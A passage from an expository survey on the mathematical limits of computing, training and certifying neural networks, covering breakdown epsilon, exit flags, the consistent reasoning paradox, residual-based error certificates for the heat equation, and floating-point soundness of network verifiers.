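In *Computability of Optimizers* (2023), Lee, Boche and Kutyniok proved that no algorithm can perform this minimization perfectly, even for a particular shallow architecture, and they expect similar results for larger networks. They state that their theorem concerns the weights and does not show that the network's function can't be approximated. Boche and colleagues describe the result as showing that no algorithm can reach near-optimal training loss on every dataset. That is a different claim, because weights far from the optimal ones can still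 give near-optimal loss.

The claim about loss is also true if the weights can be arbitrarily large, as an example with two samples shows. Let the samples be (0, 0) and (t, 1), where t ≥ 0. If t is positive, a single ReLU unit with slope 1/t fits both samples exactly, so the lowest mean square error is 0. If t is 0, the samples have the same input but different outputs, so the lowest error is 1/4, which a network reaches by returning 1/2 at that input.

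Suppose an algorithm receives t = 0 as the fractions 0, 0, 0, and so on. After reading finitely many of them, it must fix each weight to within 1, which limits how steep its network can be. A small enough positive t is consistent with the same fractions. For that t, the network has almost the same output at both inputs, so its loss is close to 1/4 or higher even though a perfect fit exists. If the weights have a known bound, a program can avoid this failure by searching a fine enough grid of weights and choosing a combination whose loss is close to the lowest.

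Bastounis and colleagues proved a result of this kind for algorithms that use random numbers, as most training methods do. They showed that for some standard cost functions, networks that approximately minimize the cost exist, but no randomized algorithm can compute one with probability greater than 1/2.

### How many digits training can deliver

The impossibility can begin at a particular level of accuracy. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, proved this for networks that recover a signal from too few measurements, as medical scanners do when they reconstruct an image. Many signals fit such measurements, and a common method is to pick one whose entries have a small total size.

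A small example shows how this leads to a jump. The task is to find numbers x₁ and x₂ that minimize |x₁| + |x₂| subject to a·x₁ + x₂ = y, with y = 1. If a is slightly above 1, the only solution is (1/a, 0). If a is slightly below 1, it is (0, 1). An algorithm that reads a as a sequence of fractions close to 1 cannot determine which case applies, and any answer it gives is at least about 0.7 from one of the two solutions. With y = 0.004, the unavoidable error shrinks to about 0.003. The algorithm can then guarantee two correct digits but not three, where K correct digits means an error of at most 10^-K. Choosing between the two solutions by coin toss succeeds half the time.

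For each fixed a other than 1, a very simple network gives the right solution for every y. The difficulty is finding that network from approximations of a, so this is a Type 2 failure. If the task is instead to compute the solution from a and y together, no computable solver exists, and the same jump causes a Type 1 failure. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022), in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*, proved a general result of the second form, showing that the solutions are not even Banach-Mazur computable. They call the largest error at which every algorithm still fails the *breakdown epsilon*.

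The theorem of Colbrook, Antun and Hansen combines three levels of accuracy. For every whole number K above 2 and every number L, there is a class of recovery problems with all of the following properties:

- No training algorithm produces networks with K correct digits for the whole class, and no randomized algorithm does so with any guaranteed probability above 1/2.
- Some algorithm achieves K − 1 digits, but every algorithm that does so, even a randomized one, needs arbitrarily many training data.
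- Some algorithm achieves K − 2 digits with no more than L training data.

Accurate networks exist for every problem in the class. The training data include arbitrarily accurate approximations of the measurements, so the middle level resembles the step function with 0 excluded, where a program always finishes but we can't know in advance how much input it will have to read.

The problems are also well-conditioned, meaning that sufficiently small changes to the data of any one of them change its solution only slightly. The solution can still jump, as it does in the small case at a = 1. Every other a has this property, but how small the change must be depends on how close a is to 1. Like the second proof for the step function, the theorem does not rely on the halting problem, and it would hold even for a machine that could solve that problem.

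*Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* (2021), a preprint by the same authors, tests two types of network on three specially constructed classes of problems. The types are LISTA, whose layers imitate the steps of an iterative solver, and the authors' own FIRENETs, which are proved accurate under extra conditions on the measurements. As the input data became more accurate, the errors stayed at about 0.30 for one type and 0.26 for the other in the first class, 0.0030 and 0.0026 in the second, and 0.0000030 and 0.0000015 in the third. Each time the networks reached K − 1 digits but not K, as the theorem predicts. The tests cover only two network types, so the claim that every algorithm fails rests on the theorem. The problems were built to contain a jump, so the results don't show how common such jumps are in medical imaging.

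### Accurate networks that are unstable

The instability that Bastounis and colleagues found in trained classifiers is also a matter of training, though not of computability. Their theorem concerns classifiers with two classes and ReLU networks of a fixed architecture. For certain classification functions and distributions of data, and with enough samples, three statements hold together with a probability above 1 − p, for any p chosen in advance:

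- Some network of the fixed architecture has the lowest possible training cost and classifies every training and validation point correctly.
- For every network of that architecture, there are at least q points in the two sets and a single small change to the input, affecting at most two coordinates, that together produce a wrong output at each of the changed points.
- A network with a different architecture is correct on all the points and on everything within a small distance of them.

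The second statement covers every network of the fixed architecture, so neither a better training algorithm nor a more powerful machine would help. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered inputs during training, still chooses from the same networks. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the size of the network has to change with the data. No stable network exists within the fixed architecture, so this is not a Type 2 failure for that architecture, although they describe it as deep learning failing to find stable networks that exist.

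The number of samples required limits where the theorem applies. The training and validation sets together must contain at least C × q^(3/2) × P^(3/2) samples, where C is a constant and P is found by adding one to the number of units in each hidden layer and multiplying the results. For a network with ten hidden layers of 99 units each, P = 100^10 = 10^20, so even with q = 1 the theorem requires at least C × 10^30 samples. It therefore applies to small networks with a great deal of data, but deep networks are usually large and have little data for their size.

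The existence of a stable network also does not provide a way to train one. The guarantee for such a network covers both the training and validation points, but a training algorithm receives the correct classes only for the training points.

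## Programs that report their own errors

Wrong answers would do less harm if users knew which answers were wrong. Boche and colleagues consider whether a machine can recognize the cases it cannot solve and ask a person for help instead of acting on a wrong answer, a question they attribute to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the roboticist Pieter Abbeel. They formalize it with an *exit flag*. For a true function f, a computable solver g and an error bound ε, the flag is 1 at the input x if |f(x) − g(x)| < ε, and 0 otherwise.

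A perfect flag gives the right value, 0 or 1, on every input. A one-sided flag only has to confirm every good answer and never confirm a bad one, so it may run forever on bad answers.

### What a perfect flag requires

An input is good if g is within ε of the truth there. A program can compute the perfect flag exactly when the set of good inputs is decidable, and a one-sided flag exists exactly when that set is semi-decidable (Boche and colleagues, Proposition 4.1). Both statements follow directly from the definitions. They are useful because they turn the flag into a classifier of good and bad inputs, so the results on classification apply to it.

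On a connected domain, a computable classifier puts every input in the same class, so a computable flag is either 1 everywhere or 0 everywhere. If it is 1 everywhere, g is accurate on every input and the flag is unnecessary. Corollary 4.3 therefore states that a solver with a perfect flag exists only if some program computes f to within ε.

The corollary is false as worded because the flag can also be 0 everywhere. For example, if the task is to compute the step function to within ε = 1/3 and g prints 5 for every input, all its answers are wrong, so a flag that always prints 0 is correct. Yet no program computes the step function to within 1/3. The corollary holds if g is right on at least one input.

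Boche and colleagues also write that a perfect flag exists for any ε when f is computable, but whether one exists also depends on the solver g. Let f(x) = x, let g always print 0, and let ε = 1. The flag must then decide whether x lies strictly between −1 and 1, and no program can do this for every real input. If the solver's error is instead below ε on every input, a flag that always prints 1 is enough.

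### A flag for the sign function

The function sgn(x) is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. For now, let sgn(0) = 1. Boche and colleagues approximate it by (2/π) arctan(x), a computable function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. For positive x the error is 1 − (2/π) arctan(x), which is below ε exactly when

x > tan(π(1 − ε)/2).

For ε = 0.1 the right-hand side is the tangent of 81 degrees, about 6.314. The approximation is therefore good when x is above 6.314 or below −6.314.

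A one-sided flag is a program that reads the fractions r_1, r_2, r_3, … and prints 1 as soon as they prove that x is in one of these two regions. For x = 7 it needs at most two fractions. Since r_2 is within 0.25 of x, it is at least 6.75, which proves that x is at least 6.5. For x = 2 the program never prints 1. It could also print 0 once the fractions prove that x lies between the two regions, and it would then run forever only on the two threshold values.

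The example has a small flaw under the usual convention that sgn(0) = 0. Since arctan(0) = 0, the approximation is exactly right at 0. That makes 0 a good input, but Boche and colleagues leave it out of their set. No one-sided flag can confirm that 0 is good, because a program that printed 1 after reading finitely many zeros would also print 1 for some tiny positive number, where the error is almost 1.

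A steeper approximation has a smaller bad region. With (2/π) arctan(1000x), the threshold falls from 6.314 to about 0.0063. Some bad region always remains, as it did for the steep network that approximated the step function.

The flag can also always stop if it is allowed to leave a few good answers unconfirmed. For the original approximation, it can read r_10 and print "confirmed" if r_10 is above 6.32 or below −6.32, and "unconfirmed" otherwise. This flag never confirms a bad answer, and it can miss good answers only for inputs whose distance from zero is between 6.314 and 6.321.

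### Exit flags in optimization

Optimization software already comes with exit flags. In *The Extended Smale's 9th Problem*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) tested the exit flag of linprog, MATLAB's routine for linear programs, which are problems of minimizing a weighted sum under linear constraints. They had it minimize x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + (1 − δ)x₂ = 1, with neither x₁ nor x₂ negative. For every δ between 0 and 1, the only solution is (1, 0).

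At every tested value of δ down to 2^-24, all three of the routine's algorithms came within 0.00003 of the solution. At δ = 2^-26, about 1.5 × 10^-8, two of them were off by 1.4 and the third by 0.12. The routine returned a flag of 1, meaning success, in every run.

An error of 1.4 is about the distance from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the two algorithms evidently ended up near the wrong corner. The sum x₁ + x₂ at that corner is only about 1.5 × 10^-8 above the minimum, so the flag would have been correct as a report that the sum was nearly minimal. Bastounis and colleagues care about where the minimum is because in applications such as medical imaging the solution is the picture. This failure does not come from computability, since δ was an exact fraction and a program calculating with exact fractions would have found (1, 0).

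They also tested MATLAB's lasso routine, which issues warnings instead of a flag. At the default settings, it gave wrong answers for every δ of 2^-7 or smaller, without warning. With the strictest tolerance, it warned about four wrong answers but not about the two for the smallest values of δ. With many more iterations allowed, it solved the case δ = 2^-15 in 23 minutes but returned nothing within 12 hours for the next three values. For the two smallest values, it still gave wrong answers immediately and without warning.

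Their Theorem 5.1 shows that better programming cannot produce a perfect exit flag for all such problems. It covers linear programs and several related methods, with inputs supplied as approximations. For any number of digits K, there is a class of inputs on which K digits are beyond the breakdown epsilon and no program can compute the exit flag of any solver. No randomized program can compute the flag with a probability above 1/2 on every input. The flag remains uncomputable even if the program is also given a close approximation to a correct solution. The theorem assumes that the solver's answers always lie close to a solution for some input in the class, which excludes solvers such as one that always prints 5.

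A correct solution is no help in checking an answer because a problem can have several solutions. An example is the earlier task of minimizing x₁ + x₂ subject to a·x₁ + x₂ = 1, whose solution jumps at a = 1, now with x₁ and x₂ both nonnegative. Suppose a lies between 0.99 and 1.01 and the tolerated error is 0.1.

1. Give the solver a = 1 as the fractions 1, 1, 1, and so on. It reads some of them and prints an answer p. For a = 1, every point on the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a solution. By the assumption on the solver, p is close to this segment, so it is correct.
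2. The answer p cannot be within 0.1 of both ends. Suppose it is further than that from (1, 0). The other case works the same way, with a below 1 instead of above.
3. If a is slightly above 1, the solver can receive the same fractions and print the same p. The only solution is now (1/a, 0), which is almost (1, 0), so p is wrong.
4. The checking program can receive (1, 0) as the correct solution in both cases, along with the same first fractions of a. It prints the same flag both times, and one of the two flags is wrong.

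This argument fails when each input has only one solution. If a solver for the step function prints 0 and someone supplies the true value, 1, comparing the two shows that the solver is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues prove that linear programs and basis pursuit, a method of recovering signals from few measurements, each also have a class of inputs for which no program can compute the flag on its own, but a program given a correct solution can.

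But a perfect flag would be enough to solve the problem. In the example, if the flag is 1, the program keeps p. If the flag is 0, a cannot equal 1, so the program can read fractions until they establish whether a is less than or greater than 1, and then print the only solution. In this sense, computing the flag is strictly harder than finding a solution.

One-sided confirmation was still enough for Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres. The proof relied on answering more than 50,000 questions about whether a linear program can keep a sum within a given limit. Bastounis and colleagues show that questions of this form are undecidable in general. In Hales's proof, however, each sum could be brought strictly below its limit, which a program can confirm from approximations.

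### The consistent reasoning paradox

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, apply the same mathematics to systems that answer questions in words. In their example, a patient receives two treatments that deliver a drug at rates a₁ and a₂, and the question is how long to give each so that she gets a total dose of 1 in the shortest time. This is the small linear program again. The answer is to use only the faster treatment, or any split if the rates are equal.

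The system receives each rate as text, which may be the code of a program that prints approximations to the rate. Every number has many such descriptions. A system *reasons consistently* if it always answers and, whenever it gets one description of a problem right, it gets all the others right too.

The paradox concerns certain collections of problems. If we list exactly one description of each problem, some program is right on the whole list, but if we allow all descriptions, every program fails on infinitely many of them. A system that always gives plausible answers must therefore be wrong infinitely often. Bastounis and colleagues call these errors hallucinations.

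A small case shows how both can be true. Let a₂ = 1, and let a₁ be 1 or some 1 ± 2^-k. A program for the list stores the one listed description of 1 and prints (1, 0) when it receives exactly that text. It runs any other text as code until the approximations differ from 1, then chooses the faster treatment. The program never gives a wrong answer, but it runs forever on every other description of 1.

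Let S be a program that always answers. A description T of the rate a₁ can simulate S on the question containing T itself, because a program can contain its own text. T prints 1 while S is running. If S stops at step k, T switches to 1 + 2^-k or 1 − 2^-k, whichever makes S's answer wrong. Since S always answers, T always switches, so S gives the wrong answer to the question containing T.

The description T contains the code of S plus a little more. This fits the paper's bound, under which a question the system fails on needs at most 3,300 characters more than the system's own code, if written in MATLAB. With 3,312 extra characters, one can write a trillion such questions. Bastounis and colleagues add that only the code that handles arithmetic counts toward the length, so the questions can be much shorter than the system's full code.

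They argue that the paradox applies to any human-level AI, because such a system must imitate people, and people answer consistently when someone rewords a question. They illustrate this with two wordings of a question about whether Lisa, at 179 cm, is taller than John, at 178 cm. But T differs from such a rewording, because finding the number it describes would require running the system under test, which people could not do reliably either. Imitating people therefore does not seem to require being right on every description.

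They also address the objection that people can only read questions of limited length. They point out that someone with a scroll bar can find the last digit of 00…01 however long the string is. But answering that question only requires looking at the end of the string.

The paper extends the results on exit flags to questions given as text. No checking program that always stops can detect all the wrong answers to these questions, even with a correct solution supplied. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that if a randomized checker is right with probability above 1/2 on every input in some set, then a deterministic checker is right on the whole set. The deterministic checker can work through the possible coin tosses until more than half of the total probability supports one verdict. They conclude that a checker can never be "almost sure", and is either completely certain or no better than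 a coin toss. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, because the deterministic checker may be unable to tell whether an input belongs to the set, so its verdicts come with no certainty. The probability in the theorem also refers to coin tosses on a single input, so a checker that is right about 95% of the questions people actually ask would not contradict it.

### Systems that may answer "I don't know"

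The last part of the paradox is that, for the same collections of problems, a system can take any description and a time limit and print either a correct answer with a mathematical proof or "I don't know". In the small case, the system reads a₁ to within 2^-M, where M serves as the time limit. If this shows that a₁ differs from 1, it prints the solution. Otherwise, it prints "I don't know".

The system is never wrong, and for any a₁ other than 1 it answers once M is large enough. For a₁ = 1 it prints "I don't know" at every M, although any split between the treatments would be correct. The user cannot tell in advance how large M must be. At M = 50, "I don't know" may mean that the rates are equal or that they differ by at most 2^-49.

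Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program without an adjustable limit can correctly answer every problem with a single solution and print "I don't know" on all the others. Their general theorem applies to any set of questions that someone wants answered. A system with an adjustable limit that never errs, and eventually answers exactly those questions, exists if and only if the set is semi-decidable and some program is right on all of it. Without the adjustable limit, the set must be decidable. If M is fixed at 50, the system still never gives a wrong answer, but it never answers some questions that have a single solution.

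These results still allow much of what Kahneman and Abbeel had in mind. Boche and colleagues conclude that the algorithms the two envisaged "can not be realized on digital hardware", since no algorithm recognizes every failure. But a flag that always prints 0 recognizes every failure, though it also raises many false alarms. Their results exclude a flag that marks every failure without any false alarms, and a machine that asks for help does not need one. It can ask whenever it cannot confirm its answer, so it will sometimes ask unnecessarily. The program that computed the step function from r_50 need only ask for help when r_50 is within 2^-50 of zero. It is then never wrong, and it asks only about inputs within 2^-49 of zero.

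On some tasks, a program that never gives a wrong answer must answer "I don't know" to every input. The program reads only finitely many fractions approximating its input before it stops, so it can confirm an answer only if that answer is also correct for all sufficiently close inputs. For the sign function, this condition fails only at 0. For the classifier that separates the fractions between 0 and 1 from the other numbers in that range, it fails at every input, because every interval contains both kinds of number.

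To write a cautious flag, a programmer also has to know where the solver is accurate. A formula gives this for the arctan approximation. But nobody has a formula for the correct label of a photograph, so a flag for a network that labels photographs must rely on something else, such as a certificate for a single answer or a statistical estimate of confidence.

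## Checking one answer or one property at a time

A program can certify a single answer when it can test that answer against the question. To confirm that 1.41 is within 0.01 of the square root of 2, a program squares 1.41 and 1.42 and checks that 2 lies between the results. The test doesn't require the exact root, and it works the same way whether 1.41 came from a formula, a guess or a neural network. The theorems on exit flags rule out a perfect flag for certain tasks, but they allow tests of particular answers.

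Many differential equations allow such a test. Solving a differential equation means finding a function whose rates of change obey a given rule. We can insert a candidate function into the rule and measure the mismatch, called the *residual*. A small residual does not by itself mean a small error; a theorem about the equation, called a *stability estimate*, is needed to link the two.

### From a residual to an error bound

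The equation u′ = −u with u(0) = 1 describes a quantity that starts at 1 and shrinks at a rate equal to its current size. The solution is e^-t, but checking a candidate v does not require knowing this. If v(0) = 1 and the residual R(t) = v′(t) + v(t) never exceeds r in absolute value, then the error of v at time t is at most r(1 − e^-t).

1. Let w = v − u be the error. Since u′ + u = 0, w satisfies w′ + w = R, and w(0) = 0.
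2. Multiply both sides by e^t. The left side becomes the derivative of e^t·w(t).
3. Integrate from 0 to t. The size of e^t·w(t) is then at most the integral of r·e^s from s = 0 to t, which is r(e^t − 1).
4. Divide by e^t to get the bound.

For example, let v(t) = 1 − t + t²/2 for t between 0 and 0.5. Its residual is t²/2, so r = 0.125, and the bound at t = 0.5 is about 0.049. The actual error there is about 0.018. The bound is correct but nearly three times the actual error, because it uses the largest residual at every moment.

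The size of the bound depends on the equation. For u′ = u, whose solutions grow, the same steps give the bound r(e^t − 1). At t = 10 this is about 22,000 times r, so a candidate with a small residual could still be far from the true solution.

The check also needs an r that bounds the residual at all times, and evaluating the residual at a few points does not guarantee this. In the example, the largest residual at the times 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 is 0.10125, which is below the true maximum. But every time is within 0.05 of one of these five, so a program that also has a bound of 0.5 on the residual's slope can add 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. This gives 0.12625, a valid bound that is only slightly too large.

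### A certificate for the heat equation

*Trustworthy AI in numerics* (Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen, 2025) develops a check of this kind for neural networks that solve partial differential equations, in which the unknown function depends on several variables. One of its two test cases is the heat equation. The task is to find the temperature u at every position x and time t, given the starting temperatures g and a boundary held at temperature 0. The temperature obeys ∂u/∂t = κΔu, where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u in each spatial direction and κ describes how quickly heat spreads through the material.

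The candidate has the form v(x, t) = B(x)·f(x, t), where f is a network and B is a fixed function that is 0 on the boundary, such as x(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1, so v is exactly right on the boundary. It can still be wrong in two ways, by starting from the wrong temperatures or by breaking the rule afterwards, and each error has its own residual.

Because the equation is linear, the error u − v also obeys a heat equation, with the second residual acting as a source of heat. Heat spreads out and escapes through the cold boundary, so a small starting error and a weak source cannot build up to a large error. Haugen and colleagues worked out the constants in the resulting estimate:

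E ≤ (1 + 1/√κ + √κ)·‖g − v(·, 0)‖ + (2 + 1/√κ + 1/κ)/√λ₁ · ‖∂v/∂t − κΔv‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the integral of the squared quantity. In the experiments, where the domain is a unit cube and time runs from 0 to 1, this is the root mean square. λ₁ depends on the domain and equals dπ² for a unit cube in d dimensions. E is the largest root-mean-square error at any time, plus measures of the error in the temperature's slopes and rate of change.

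Everything on the right-hand side depends on the known functions g and v. To bound it rigorously, the algorithm goes through three steps:

1. It divides space and time into small boxes. At the centre of each box, it computes the residual and its slopes, which give a linear approximation to the residual. The integral of the square of this approximation has a simple formula.
2. It bounds how far the residual can depart from the approximation inside the box. This takes bounds on the residual's second derivatives. Since the residual already contains second derivatives of the network, the algorithm needs bounds on the network's derivatives up to the fourth order. It finds them layer by layer, by tracking how much each unit's value and derivatives can vary across the box.
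3. It adds up the integrals and the allowances for error. The sum is never too small, and the guaranteed excess shrinks with the square of the box width.

A cruder version uses only the residual's value at the centre of each box. For the starting temperatures in one dimension, it gave a bound of 0.0031, while the linear version gave 0.000073 on the same grid.

Haugen and colleagues tested the check on physics-informed neural networks, which learn by reducing the residuals at sample points instead of imitating known solutions. The check does not depend on how the training was done. The starting temperature was a product of sine waves with a peak of 1, κ was 0.1, and the networks had two to four hidden layers of 128 units. In this table of the results for the heat equation, upper bounds are rounded up:

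| Space dimensions | Boxes | Estimated residual of the equation | Proven bound on that residual | Certified bound on E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 | 0.00099 | 0.00100 | 0.0052 |
| 2 | 67.5 million | 0.00101 | 0.00103 | 0.0037 |
| 3 | 500 million, some then subdivided | 0.00100 | 0.00190 | 0.0056 |

An intermediate inequality in the proof gives a better bound for users who need only the temperature. In one dimension, the root-mean-square error at any time is at most about 0.0011. A second estimate, which also covers errors in the second derivatives, gives bounds between 0.019 and 0.036. Haugen and colleagues treated the wave equation in the same way, with a different measure of error, and obtained bounds between 0.025 and 0.040.

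These are easy test problems. The exact temperature is the starting temperature multiplied by e^(−0.1dπ²t), so finding it doesn't require a network. The tables do not compare the bounds with the true errors, although this formula would have made that possible. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables. In three dimensions, the wave equation took a billion boxes, and the proven bound on its residual was still more than three times the estimate. Ten space dimensions plus time would take 10^11 boxes, even with only ten in each direction.

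The description of the task must also include bounds on the derivatives of g, because the values of g alone don't limit how it behaves between the points where the algorithm evaluates it.

### When the check does not certify

Given a tolerance, the program computes the bound, stops if the bound is below the tolerance, and otherwise halves the boxes and tries again. It always stops if the right-hand side of the stability estimate, calculated with the exact residuals, is below the tolerance. If only the true error is below the tolerance, it may run forever. For example, smaller boxes can barely improve the one-dimensional heat network's certified bound of 0.0052, because the allowance for the boxes is already tiny. With a tolerance of 0.0045, the program would never stop, even if the network were that accurate.

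This makes the check weaker than the one-sided flags described earlier, which confirm every good answer. It confirms only those that the stability estimate shows to be good, and it never reports that an answer is bad.

Haugen and colleagues handle this by checking a sequence of networks, such as those produced during training. The program alternates among the networks, refining the check for each, and returns the first network that passes. If some of the networks come arbitrarily close to the true solution, including its derivatives up to second order, one of them will eventually pass. But training is not guaranteed to produce such a sequence.

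In principle, training is unnecessary. If the solution is smooth enough for networks to approximate it and these derivatives as closely as desired, then checking all networks with rational weights one by one will eventually find one that solves the equation to the chosen accuracy. This search would be hopelessly slow, but it means that the heat equation with smooth data has no Type 1 failure. There is still no guarantee that a practical training method will find a good network.

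Haugen and colleagues argue that checking afterwards is the natural option because optimization problems like those in training are undecidable in general. The theorems they cite concern worst cases in certain classes of problems and do not show that training must fail on the heat equation.

### Properties that do not mention the truth

The heat equation determines the correct answer, so a program can check a candidate answer against the equation. Nothing similar determines the correct label for a photograph. A program can still prove facts about the network itself, such as that it assigns the same label to all inputs within a given distance of a photograph.

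Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state the general problem as showing that whenever an input lies in a set X, the network's output lies in a set Y. When the property to check is that the label stays the same, X contains all inputs within some radius of the photograph, and Y contains all outputs that give the original label the highest score, whether or not that label is correct.

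For example, the output of the seven-parameter network from earlier rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.001, and an output above 1/2 means class 2. For all inputs within 0.0001 of x = 0.0002, the output lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so the label is always class 1 and the property holds. But the label is wrong for all of these inputs, because they are positive and the step function puts positive inputs in class 2.

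A program can decide whether the property holds if the network uses ReLU, its weights are fractions, and linear inequalities with fractions as coefficients define X and Y. Each ReLU unit is either off, returning 0, or on, returning its input. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function, and linear inequalities describe the inputs that produce this pattern. The program can then check whether some input in X has this pattern and an output outside Y by solving linear inequalities with exact fractions. With N units there are at most 2^N patterns, so the program can try them all.

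This does not contradict the earlier impossibility results, because the program receives the weights as exact fractions and not through approximations.

Trying every on/off pattern would take too long for a network with 300 units, which has about 2 × 10^90 of them. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a method that avoids trying most patterns by splitting a unit into its on and off cases only when necessary. They also proved that deciding whether some input violates such a property is NP-complete. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) cites this result.

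Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows why. The puzzle has n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Deciding whether some choice of values satisfies all the conditions is a standard NP-complete problem.

1. Let each variable be an input x_i between 0 (no) and 1 (yes).
2. For each variable, two ReLU units compute the distance of x_i from 1/2. This distance is at most 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 only if x_i is 0 or 1.
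3. For each condition, one more unit computes a penalty. For the condition above, it is ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the penalty is 0 if they satisfy the condition and 1 if they do not.
4. The network adds the distances and subtracts the penalties. Its output reaches n/2 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Proving that the output always stays below n/2 therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution, even though the network has only one hidden layer.

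Faster methods do not decide every case. Liu and colleagues call a method *sound* if it reports that a property holds only when it does, and *complete* if it also never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. A simple sound method calculates a range for each unit separately. If x lies between 0.0012 and 0.0018, one middle unit of the small network returns a value between 1.2 and 1.8, and the other returns a value between 0.2 and 0.8. Subtracting the second range from the first gives an output between 0.4 and 1.6, so the method cannot confirm that the output exceeds 1/2. The true output is 1 for all these inputs, but the method does not account for the two units rising together. Like the system that may answer "I don't know", it never gives a false guarantee, but it fails to confirm some properties that hold.

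### Certificates for a sample and for future inputs

A certificate around one input does not cover inputs further away. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) examines what this means for a network that developers have checked only on a sample of data. Its theorem concerns two classes of data separated by a fixed margin.

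The construction places the points of class 1 at the corners of a cube in n dimensions, where every coordinate is 1/√n or −1/√n. The points of class 0 lie well outside the cube. One network assigns class 1 to everything in the cube, including its surface. It classifies all the data correctly, but every corner lies on the border between the two classes. A small random change to a corner keeps the label only if it points inward in all n coordinates, which happens with probability 2^-n. Corners make up about half the data, so in high dimensions almost any small change alters the label for about that share of the points.

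A second network, which uses a slightly larger cube, also classifies all the data correctly, and small changes do not affect its labels. The two networks have the same architecture and weights, and their biases can be as close as desired. Both have zero loss, so training based only on the loss does not favor the second. In the earlier theorem by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, by contrast, no network of the given architecture was stable.

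Bastounis and colleagues add that limiting the size of the weights does not help, because the instability comes from where the border lies. The loss does not reveal this instability, but checking whether the label stays the same within a small radius separates the two networks. For a corner of the cube, this check only has to compare the radius with the distance to each of the 2n faces.

The last part of the theorem concerns verification. Suppose k of the 2^n corners move outward onto the border of the larger cube. The second network is unstable at these corners, and a future input falls on one of them with probability k/2^(n+1), which is about one in two million for n = 20 and k = 1. In that case, a sample of 10,000 points has a more than 99% chance of missing the unstable corner, and if it does, every point in the sample receives a valid certificate. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that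 there is "no guarantee whatsoever" that the certificate remains valid for future data, and that reducing the risk requires a sample size that grows exponentially with n.

Samples that large are needed only to find failures this rare. If 10,000 independent inputs all pass, a failure rate above 0.03% is unlikely, because at that rate the sample would contain at least one failure about 95% of the time. This holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the sample, and an opponent could deliberately choose inputs from the bad corner. A user can also run the check on each new input as it arrives, since the check doesn't need the correct label. It would not certify the answer at the bad corner.

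### The verified network and the deployed network

The corner example depends on numbers such as 1/√2 that a computer cannot store exactly. Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, because rounding removes the 1. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives the correct result, 1.

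Szász and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. A verifier has theoretical soundness if its bounds contain the output that the network would have in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier computes with rounded numbers. It has practical soundness if its bounds contain the output that the deployed network produces, on hardware where the order of operations may vary from run to run. In the example, a verifier that subtracts first can report lower and upper bounds of 1, which are correct in exact arithmetic, but a machine that adds first returns 0, which is outside those bounds.

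They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for methods that track ranges of values, and they claim that all the leading verifiers they know of lack practical soundness. The proof that a verifier gives therefore covers a different function from the one that runs, and someone has to show separately that the two are close enough. This does not mean that verified networks usually misbehave.

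Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding errors matter for one fast method. The method calculates an upper bound on how steeply the difference between any two of the network's scores can change as the input changes. If the highest score leads each other score by more than the bound for that pair multiplied by a given radius, the label cannot change within that radius of the input. The bound usually overestimates the steepness, so one might expect the extra margin to absorb any rounding errors.

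A certifier with a formal proof of correctness can still be wrong about the network as it runs. Murray tested one that calculates with exact fractions. For three 32-bit image classifiers, he found false certificates, where the running network changed its label within the certified radius. These radii were at most about 2 × 10^-6, while the usual radii for these networks are between 0.14 and 0.3. At the usual radii, a search starting from ordinary test images found no false certificates until Murray altered the networks to enlarge their rounding errors. The alteration barely changed the networks' accuracy, and the certifier could not detect it because the networks behaved almost as before in exact arithmetic.

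To remedy this, Murray calculates how far rounding can move the scores anywhere within the radius and requires that much extra lead. With this requirement, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the check certifies fell from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, or to 27.52% when Murray also used measurements from a more precise run of the network. In the 64-bit format, the extra requirement did not reduce the number of certificates. For the altered networks, the new check safely certifies nothing.

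The certificates for the heat equation also rely on formulas that assume exact arithmetic. Rounding probably matters little for a bound of 0.005, but a complete proof would have to account for it, both in the network and in the sum over millions of boxes. Even Murray's guarantee covers only networks that use standard rounding rules. Some specialized chips and combined operations depart from those rules, and a network that uses them needs a separate analysis.

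## Describing the task in whole numbers

A digital camera supplies a file with one whole number per pixel, not ever better approximations of each pixel's brightness. *Quantization* means replacing real numbers with values from a fixed grid, such as these whole numbers. If the ground-truth description allows only grid values as inputs, most of the impossibility results no longer apply.

### Exact arithmetic on a grid

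Boche and colleagues study the simplest version, fixed-point quantization, in which the machine works only with multiples of b^-k for a chosen base b and number of places k. For b = 10 and k = 2, these are 0, ±0.01, ±0.02 and so on. Multiplying by b^k turns these multiples into the whole numbers, so Boche and colleagues state their results for whole numbers.

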